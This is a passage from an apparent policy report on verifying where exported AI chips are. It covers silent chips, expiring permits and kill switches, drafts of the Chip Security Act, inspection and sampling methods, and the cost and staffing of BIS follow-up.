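If every smuggler files the form, the undeclared chips will all belong to honest owners, and inspectors who concentrate on them will find no smuggling. The rule works only if a false declaration is riskier for a smuggler than silence. BIS could visit some declared chips at random and require a new declaration whenever a return date passes. A false declaration would also give prosecutors a specific lie to charge, which a missing signal doesn't. Honest owners would have to reveal unfinished buildings and unused stock, so BIS would need to keep that information from their competitors.

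A rule that requires owners to explain gaps applies after a chip goes silent. It doesn't make chips in permitted locations any less likely to go silent, but it changes what BIS has to prove, because an owner who gives no explanation has broken the rule wherever the chips are.

Honest owners sometimes don't know why a chip has gone silent, as Lablup's unexplained server failures show. A regulator that punished "we don't know" would punish some careful operators and encourage the rest to invent an explanation. It would do better to accept a fresh reply from the chip as enough in most cases and ask for documents only if the chip is still missing, since smugglers can forge a repair ticket or a waybill more easily than a signed reply. Its questions should also cover only where the chip is and whether it has power. Otherwise, officials could use a routine outage to find out what a customer is computing.

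### Losing the next shipment

BIS could refuse new export licenses to an owner whose chips stay unaccounted for. This may be a heavier penalty than a fine for a company that wants to keep growing. Say a neocloud could make $5 million by diverting some of its chips, but expects to earn $50 million from its next order. Diversion pays only if the neocloud thinks its chance of getting caught is below 10%. A shell company that never planned a second order would lose nothing from being refused a license.

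A deposit would put some pressure on the shell company. The buyer would leave money with the seller and get it back as the chips kept reporting. A 10% deposit on 2,000 chips at $27,000 each would be $5.4 million. That might deter a small smuggler, but it would also tie up money that an honest start-up needs for its building.

The threat of losing licenses can cause harm. A rival could put a data center's next shipment at risk by cutting its connection, and a government could hold up licenses over an unrelated trade dispute. The penalty should therefore apply only when an owner can't show where the chips are by any accepted method, including an inspection, and not just because a reply is missing.

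### Chips that stop working unless renewed

Under a more drastic rule, a chip would need regular permission to keep running. Its firmware would require a permit, a signed message that names that chip and allows, say, 90 days of operation. The firmware would check the signature, count down the running time and slow or stop the chip when it runs out. The issuer would grant the next permit only after a timed reply or an inspection had confirmed the chip's location.

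Silence would then need much less interpretation, because a chip that stayed out of contact would soon be useless. If smugglers took a chip at a random point in its 90 days, they would get 45 days of use on average, about 2.5% of a five-year life. A chip that left the factory without a permit would never start, so the rule would affect chips that smugglers divert before first use, the case that location checks handle worst. It would work even against a shell company that doesn't care about future licenses.

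It would also suit honest chips that can't report. A chip in a crate uses up no running time. A chip in an air-gapped building only has to receive its permit, which staff could carry in on a drive or send through a data diode that only lets data in. An inspector would still have to confirm the chip's location before each renewal.

The main objection is that whoever controls the permits can shut down other people's computers. If the service that issues them failed for ten days and every chip renewed on its last day, about 11% of the fleet would stop. Renewing a month early would avoid this, but if the issuer deliberately refused to renew permits, every chip would still stop within 90 days. A foreign bank or hospital would have to trust the US government never to use that power in a dispute, and some buyers would choose another country's chips. Nvidia has said that its chips should not have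 kill switches.

A flaw in the permit check could also let smugglers unlock every chip of the same model, and a stolen signing key would let them issue their own permits. False alarms would do far more harm than they do when the only consequence is a phone call. In the simulation by Rajaraman and colleagues, disabling chips after a single failed check shut down more than half of the legitimate ones, and stopping even one GPU can interrupt a large training job.

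A one-time activation looks like a better trade-off. The chip would leave the factory locked, unlock after its first valid reply from the declared region and never lock again. Nobody could use the lock to shut down a running data center, but chips diverted in transit would be unusable unless someone broke it. A smuggler could still activate the chips in Malaysia and then ship them to China, so BIS would need the other rules to notice that they had stopped reporting.

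### The Chip Security Act, draft by draft

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The table compares that bill with three later texts. The July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is a proposed replacement text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the March version, which Rehman quotes. The last text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defense bill in June.

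| Version | Deadline for the requirement | What a security mechanism must check | When a company must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Location | On "credible information" of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering |
| July 2025 | One year | Location | The same |
| March 2026 | One year | Illegal diversion to a "destination of concern" | When the mechanism can't confirm that no such diversion has occurred |
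| June 2026 | One year | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow | The same, but only if Commerce chooses to require it |

The May text didn't specify which methods would qualify. The July draft listed audits or inventories at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and ping-based checks with a trusted landmark. It also allowed other methods. These are alternatives, so an air-gapped site can comply without replying to a ping. As Rehman points out, Commerce decides which method applies. The June amendment lets the department choose different methods for different regions and companies.

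The list covers unpowered chips less well. Its audits take place at the buyer's "approved destination," and a warehouse where chips wait for an unfinished building may not be one. Commerce could use the catch-all for other methods, perhaps to accept sealed crates. The June text also widens certification to any entity the department considers reliable, but keeps a condition about control by an American company, so it isn't clear whether a foreign defense ministry could vouch for its own data center.

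The change in the reporting duty matters most for chips that don't reply. Under the 2025 wording, a company had to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong, and a missing reply alone would probably not have counted. The March version requires a report whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A missing reply could therefore trigger a report even if nobody suspects diversion. In June, the wording changed from "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include," so Commerce could drop the duty.

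Neither version specifies how long a reasonable time is or whether BIS should treat an unconfirmed chip as missing, broken or diverted. What a chip's silence means also depends on the verification method. If a GPU in Johor is off for 40 days, a ping-based check has failed to confirm where it is. But if Commerce has chosen an audit every six months for that owner, nobody expected a reply and there may be nothing to report.

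The newer versions also set an easier test of location, based on whether a chip is in a "destination of concern". That means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce adds. A timed reply that rules out China would meet much of the requirement, even if it couldn't distinguish between neighboring buildings in Johor. But all the other rules depend on registration, and the June text allows Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user without requiring it to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory.

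### What the kill-switch clause does

The May 2025 text had no clause on kill switches. It even required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included ways to disable them. The June 2026 amendment no longer requires that study.

The July draft added a clause that the June amendment keeps. It says that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. A permit that expires would almost certainly fall under this clause, and a one-time activation lock probably would too, because the chip couldn't work until someone unlocked it.

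The bill's clause on kill switches limits what the bill tells Commerce to require. It doesn't stop manufacturers from voluntarily building chips with kill switches, and the June text leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A similar clause says the bill doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. At least under this law, Commerce would therefore have to rely mainly on software, firmware and inspections.

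### Who decides what is feasible?

All four versions limit the requirement to "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment." This partly answers the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. If a technique doesn't work when the bill becomes law, the first round of rules can't require it. Commerce would still have to decide whether a demonstration on a few H100s shows that timing is feasible for a whole fleet.

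Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Fund calls this a catch-22 because companies that oppose deployment then cite the lack of deployment. Its objection is fair if validation means waiting until every data center has the software. But a trial at 50 varied sites would be much quicker and would measure how often legitimately used chips fail to reply, which the demonstrations have not measured.

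Nvidia's position is less clear. The Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop," which fits what Representative Bill Foster remembers its engineers saying in private. Nvidia could believe this and still doubt that every customer could run the software. But since November it has required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so it can hardly argue that reporting is impractical at ordinary commercial sites.

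Supporters see the bill as a way to keep exporting. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence they won't reach the Chinese military. The day before the committee vote, *Action Alert* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, urged members to back the bill. The Action Fund says that without verification, Washington has to choose between blocking sales to risky regions and tolerating smuggling. The June text asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms. That would reward honest owners for reporting as well as penalize silence, as the disclosure argument requires.

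The Action Fund also reassures buyers that companies would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That matches the 2025 drafts but not the March version, which would also require companies to report chips they couldn't confirm. A customer whose data center has a poor connection could be reported to the government without having done anything wrong.

### Where the bill stands

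The committee passed its version 42–0 on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other China measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure is much more likely to pass as part of one than on its own.

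Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. He gave it on December 3, 2026, shortly before questioning Huang, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of methods after the talks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to."

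The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. They describe those requirements only in general terms, so we can't assume that Congress will pass the June wording. If the one-year deadline stands and the president signs the bill this month, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the law passes.

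### Remote access and location

BIS tightened its rules on remote access to chips in November 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defense bill would make Commerce require a license for such access. Location checks can't enforce these rules, because using a chip remotely doesn't move it.

The rule could still affect how regulators should interpret silence. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have more reason to buy smuggled ones, so the starting probability of diversion may rise. But chips may also go silent more often without being diverted, if owners resell chips they can no longer rent out or block reports to hide a forbidden customer.

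## How would a silent chip be followed up, and at what cost?

A regulator would start by repeating the check and calling the owner, and would send an inspector only if the chip was still unaccounted for. Running the landmarks would cost perhaps $12.5 million a year at most, which is little compared with the value of the chips. Staffing would limit follow-up more than money would. For an illustrative fleet of a million chips, BIS's foreign officers could plausibly make the necessary visits if owners had a month to fix a silent chip, but not if owners had only a week.

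### From a repeated check to an enforcement case

Suppose 40 GPUs in Johor haven't replied for 30 days. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering the methods, with timing as the first line of detection and inspections for cases that look wrong. They name three possible actors: BIS, the exporter, and private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. A full sequence might look like this:

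| Step | Who would do it | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Landmark operator | Whether the outage was temporary | The cause, if no reply comes |
| Ask the owner | Exporter | Whether the owner has an explanation | Whether the explanation is true |
| Compare records | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Whether the documents agree | Forgery, and any move since |
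| Inspect by video | Auditor or BIS | Whether the right-looking equipment is there | Whether it is genuine |
| Request a return | BIS or auditor | Whether the chosen chips exist and were nearby | Where the other chips are |
| Visit | Auditor or BIS | Whether the chips are there that day | Where any missing chips went |
| Open a case | BIS, with the Justice Department for crimes | Whether someone broke the law | Often, where the chips are now |

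The steps need deadlines that both sides know in advance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which is about checks between rival states, warns that the checks stop deterring anyone if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement soon collapses if the inspecting side treats every bug as a violation. It recommends an agreed series of disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. For the 40 GPUs in Johor, this could mean a video inspection in the second month and a visit in the third, regardless of the owner's explanations.

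The exporter is the natural choice to make the first call, because it has the serial numbers and the customer's contact details. But it also wants to sell that customer more chips, which gives it a reason to accept a weak explanation. Requiring the case to pass to BIS after a fixed time would limit that risk. If the chips went through several resellers, the exporter may not know whom to call, and that alone would justify moving to the next step.

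To compare records, a reviewer first checks that the license, purchase order and end-use statement name the same parties, quantities and destination, then compares those documents with the carrier's and warehouse's records. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the authority to conduct such reviews, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so.

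BIS's files are of limited help because they show what a company has received over the years, not what it has now. Foreign data centers that BIS approves in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs. An auditor at an ordinary site may therefore have no earlier inventory to compare with the owner's answer.

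### Inspection by video

A video inspection can use fixed cameras or one carried by an employee. Avellar and Grunewald propose that fixed cameras sign their footage with a key stored in the hardware and add the time and place. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record anyone who covered it. Installing these cameras takes some work, so they suit a site with repeated alarms better than one with a single silent rack.

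In the walkthrough version, the auditor directs the employee over a live video link and might ask them to open a particular rack or hold a code up to the camera. Unpredictable requests make it harder to use an old recording, but they may not defeat software that generates convincing video in real time, the threat that most worries Avellar and Grunewald here. One defense for fixed cameras comes from nuclear safeguards, where laser scanners also monitor the space around an object, so a forger would have to fool both systems at once.

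They rate both kinds of video inspection as only moderately effective, below visits, returns and timing. Someone watching a video can't tell a working server from a good replica. Having the GPU sign a challenge on screen wouldn't prove its location either, because a GPU in Shenzhen could have signed it and sent the result to Johor. But many long silences may have simple causes, such as a building that has no power yet, which a video walkthrough can quickly confirm.

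### Sending for the chip

The inspector can have the owner send the chip in instead of traveling to it. This idea appeared in a CNAS report (2023), and Avellar and Grunewald develop it. BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random from a register, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check the chips against the records and send them back. A refusal, a late arrival or a sign of tampering leads to an investigation or a visit.

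The method suits silent chips because it works without power or a network connection, and a GPU in a crate is even easier to mail than one in a server. It works less well where security rules forbid taking hardware out of the building. It is also awkward for Nvidia's newest racks, whose GPUs share circuit boards with other processors, because the owner would have to send in the whole board.

The two-day deadline makes it difficult to smuggle a chip back into the country in time, but a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours and a single GPU fits in hand luggage. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records show where it collected the package. Asking for 20 chips at once would also help, since the owner would have to find and remove all of them in China and get them across a border before the deadline.

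Owners could cheat by moving the right serial number to the wrong chip or by sending a replica. Embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to notice this, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Requiring each GPU to sign a challenge on a test server at the embassy would be a stronger safeguard.

They expect little disruption, because a site with 2,000 GPUs already replaces about nine a year, and BIS could lend spare chips while the originals were away. That is reasonable for an occasional spot check. But an inspector may need 29 chips for a confident answer, which is more than such a site ordinarily replaces in three years.

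### Visits and the replica servers

Before a visit, the company would send the inspector its license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. The inspector would then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, photograph the equipment and file a report. Even without a reliable list, a visit can expose a large fraud, for example by showing that the address of a buyer that took delivery of 10,000 GPUs is a small office.

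Smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly staged replica servers, which shows how a visit can go wrong. In Avellar and Grunewald's account of the 2026 indictment, one of the three defendants also posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only compared the replicas' copied stickers with a list could have found no discrepancy.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company name its representatives beforehand, so that the inspector can check their identities at the door. They also want the inspector to look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. Attestation, in which a powered-on chip signs a challenge, is the best remedy but takes longer than reading a label, so they suggest screening the equipment by serial number and confirming the result by attestation.

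An inspector may visit a silent chip solely to power it up. If the GPU passes a timed check with a portable landmark, the inspector has found it and can investigate why it wasn't reporting. If it can't start, the inspector could send it to the manufacturer, which can examine the silicon. Since it's common to have one dead GPU, the owner would need a very good explanation only for something more unusual, such as 40 dead GPUs with fresh labels.

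### How many chips to test

An inspector rarely has to test every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspector tests m chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If 10% of the chips are missing, each test has a 90% chance of selecting a chip that is present. The chance that all 29 tests select chips that are present is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so 29 tests have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

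| Share of chips missing | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, as long as it has many more chips than the inspector tests. Sampling is therefore very efficient for catching a shell company that has shipped half its servers elsewhere, but much less so for catching an employee who has stolen a few GPUs. If all 29 tested chips pass at a site with 2,000 chips, almost 200 could still be missing, worth about $5.4 million at $27,000 each.

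The formula also assumes that the inspector recognizes a missing chip. Suppose 10% of the GPUs are replicas and the inspector spots only half of the replicas tested. The effective share falls to 5%, so the inspector needs 59 tests instead of 29. If the replicas always pass, testing more GPUs will not reveal them.

The inspector has to choose the sample, preferably while at the racks, and should draw it from the chips that went silent. Chips in racks that reply every day have already responded using their keys, so including them would dilute the sample.

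### When the chips are gone

The owner of an empty rack may have lawfully sold or scrapped the GPUs, so the empty rack doesn't prove a crime. If the owner can't account for them, BIS can open a case. BIS itself can impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but in a criminal case the Justice Department must obtain an indictment and usually an extradition.

Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* puts the maximum civil fine at about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. For 2,000 GPUs at $27,000 each, twice the value is $108 million. BIS is unlikely to collect that from a shell company that has disappeared.

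BIS also has a sanction for cases that it can't resolve. Its Unverified List names foreign companies whose reliability it couldn't confirm through an end-use check (a check on a foreign buyer before or after shipment). Export Compliance Daily reported 18 additions to the list in one round. Companies that evade the checks can end up on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them more severely. These lists let BIS penalize companies that refuse to cooperate without having to prove that the chips went to China.

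License conditions could establish the right to inspect before a dispute arises. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies from the new license requirement for five countries, provided the exporter reports. For other buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, BIS could make a license conditional on accepting visits and return requests.

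### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development for timed replies at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite Brass and Aarne's 2024 study, but IAPS's summary of that study puts the cost of setting up a system and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. The lower figure may suit a small software-only system, but the higher range is safer for planning, and its upper end is only the price of about 460 GPUs.

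Neither estimate shows whether the money would be better spent on inspections. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says CSET modeled the cost of each method, and the number of diverted chips it should detect, in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did, probably because a landmark costs about the same whether it checks 1,000 chips or 100,000, while inspectors need more time for each additional site.

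The comparison depends on what counts as detecting a chip, because most diverted chips will probably be silent. Take the earlier fleet of 100,000 chips, with 950 silent diverted chips and 50 that reply. Suppose the landmarks cost $12.5 million a year and it costs $1,000 on average to find out where one chip is:

| Method | Diverted chips found | Cost per diverted chip found |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up every silence, 5% of honest chips silent | 950 | $19,400 |
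| Follow up every silence, 20% of honest chips silent | 950 | $35,000 |
| Ignore silence and investigate only suspicious replies | At most 50 | At least $250,000 |
| Check chips at random, without landmarks | 1 per 100 checked | $100,000 |

In this example, ignoring silence overturns CSET's result unless the landmarks are cheap, but quadrupling the share of honest chips that are silent does not. If the landmarks cost $2.5 million a year, the figure in the third row could be as low as $50,000. A model that counted every silent diverted chip as found would therefore be too favorable to timing if BIS did nothing about silence.

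The $1,000 per chip is a guess, and the comparison depends on it. If inspectors could test a whole building at $100 per chip, random checks would cost $10,000 per diverted chip, less than the $13,800 for landmarks and follow-up. But if the same network of landmarks served a fleet of a million chips, the cost with landmarks would fall to about $1,900 per diverted chip, so timing is better value for large fleets than for small ones.

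Some chips are legitimately offline, and diverted chips could be falsely declared to be among them. If half the diverted chips were declared to be in storage and nobody checked, timing would miss that half, however cheap it was. CSET's *Export Controls* page says the best approach would probably combine timing with small numbers of physical inspections. Some of those inspections should go to chips that the landmarks can't reach, even if visits prompted by a missed reply find more diverted chips per dollar.

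### Can BIS handle the work?

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. It has few export control officers, who are posted abroad and check on foreign buyers. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) counted 12, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25 before the latest proposed expansion. These officers cover all kinds of controlled goods, not just AI chips. Officers check less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year once they have been shipped, according to an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026).

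To estimate the extra work, take a million monitored chips with the same rates of outages, storage and diversion as the earlier fleet. Suppose chips go silent in groups of 20, and each group is one case. Calls and records clear 90% of the honest cases, and inspectors visit the rest along with every real diversion. The number of visits then depends heavily on how long a chip may stay silent before anyone follows it up:

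| Deadline | Honest cases a year | Diversion cases a year | Visits a year | Visits per officer, with 25 officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25,000 | 240 | 2,700 | 110 |
| 30 days | 1,200 | 240 | 360 | 14 |
| 90 days | 700 | 240 | 310 | 12 |

Each officer would make about two chip visits a week on top of existing duties with a 7-day deadline, and little more than one a month with a 30-day deadline. The number of visits also depends on whether chips go silent in groups. If they went silent one at a time, the 30-day deadline would lead to about 7,000 visits a year, or more than one per officer every working day.

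Averages also don't show where the officers are stationed. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reported that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That may have changed as the number of officers grew, but if half of the 360 visits were in that region, one officer would have to make more than three a week. Accredited auditors could take over many routine visits. Since owners or exporters would probably pay them, BIS should choose which auditor goes where and repeat some inspections itself.

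At an assumed $10,000 each, 360 visits would cost $3.6 million, or about 1.5% of BIS's 2026 budget. Investigating the resulting cases may be harder than paying for the visits. The example produces 240 diversion cases a year, while indictments and journalists have so far revealed just over ten AI chip smuggling schemes, according to Feldgoise. Many of the 240 cases could belong to the same scheme, but investigators would have to establish that.

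BIS has had trouble with this stage before. In a separate audit, Commerce OIG (2026) found that staff didn't always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable end-use check, or complete enforcement action when they couldn't verify a buyer. Inspectors' evidence also failed to reach supervisors for review. The audit covered exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, so BIS may have improved since, but a silent chip would require the same kind of follow-up.

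BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. The new posts would include 290 enforcement agents and 40 export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Under the 30-day deadline, 65 officers would each make five or six visits a year. The request also includes 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. If those staff shared the 240 diversion cases, each would handle about four a year, on top of their work on every other controlled product.
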